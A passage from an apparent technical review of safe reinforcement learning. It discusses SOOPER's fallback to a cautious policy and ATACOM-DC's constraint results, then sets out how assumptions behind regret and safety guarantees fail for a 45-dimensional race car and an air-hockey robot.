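*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy trained on recorded data or in a simulator. At every step, the learner adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that will follow if it takes its next action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

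Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the pessimistic estimate is 5. The sum is 9, so the learner may go ahead. If the next step costs 2 and the estimate stays at 5, the sum rises to 11 and the cautious policy takes over. S-OPS, by contrast, chooses between its safe policy and its promising one before the episode, so it cannot react if the episode goes badly.

The learner improves its own policy in a simulation based on its model. A simulated episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have got from there. It therefore learns to avoid the takeover when it can get more reward by itself. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which standard deep-learning methods can handle.

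Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode of SOOPER satisfies the expected-cost limit with high probability, and they bound its total regret. Their analysis assumes that the best policy has an expected cost at least slightly below the limit. They report that SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than competing methods in simulated benchmarks, and that it also worked on hardware. The later paper in which SBSRL earned more reward than SOOPER shares four authors with the SOOPER paper, and neither result is an independent replication.

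A third line of work compares a constrained learner's violations during training with those of Soft Actor-Critic, a popular learner without constraints. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the constrained learner, ATACOM-DC, kept violations close to zero throughout training and performed about as well as Soft Actor-Critic by the end. In some tasks, the best unconstrained policy was also safe, so testing only the final policy could not have shown any benefit from the constraint.

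### Where the assumptions of the theorems fail

Most regret bounds for CMDPs assume a finite set of states that the learner can visit repeatedly. The race car's state consists of 45 numbers and never repeats exactly. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁵ possible states, so a bound that grows with the number of states, S, is useless. The theory of SBSRL instead assumes that the machine's behaviour is smooth, with a known bound on how irregular it can be. Vignola and colleagues state that these theorems do not cover the neural-network version.

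Every safety guarantee also requires confidence intervals that contain the true values. Five neural networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong in a situation the data do not cover. Vignola and colleagues start from recorded data because networks trained from scratch usually give inaccurate estimates of their uncertainty.

A model can also omit something important. In tests of ATACOM-DC, an air-hockey robot learned to shoot faster and more precisely, but its speed may cause small violations because the model omits the motors' torques and the low-level controller. Even with a perfect model, a neural-network learner solves its constrained problem only approximately, so the policy it uses may fail the test that the theorem relies on.

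The cost signal may not capture the harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a smooth numerical penalty may not represent a rare but catastrophic violation. The race car's cost counts collision energy, so a near miss at full speed adds nothing to it. The limit of 15 applies to the expected cost, so a policy still satisfies it if 1% of episodes have a crash with a cost of 1,500 and the rest have no collisions. Such a policy would have about a 10% chance of completing 225 episodes, the total across the three hardware runs, without a crash.

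Finally, the theorems for episodes assume that each episode starts afresh, regardless of what happened in the previous one. In the laboratory, someone has to put the car back at the start. Vignola and colleagues describe such resets as difficult in practice and leave learning without them to future work. A serious crash may also destroy the car, and then a bound on the total violation over T episodes no longer describes the loss. Li and colleagues' method for machines in continuous operation needs no resets, but its guarantee covers only linear dynamics.
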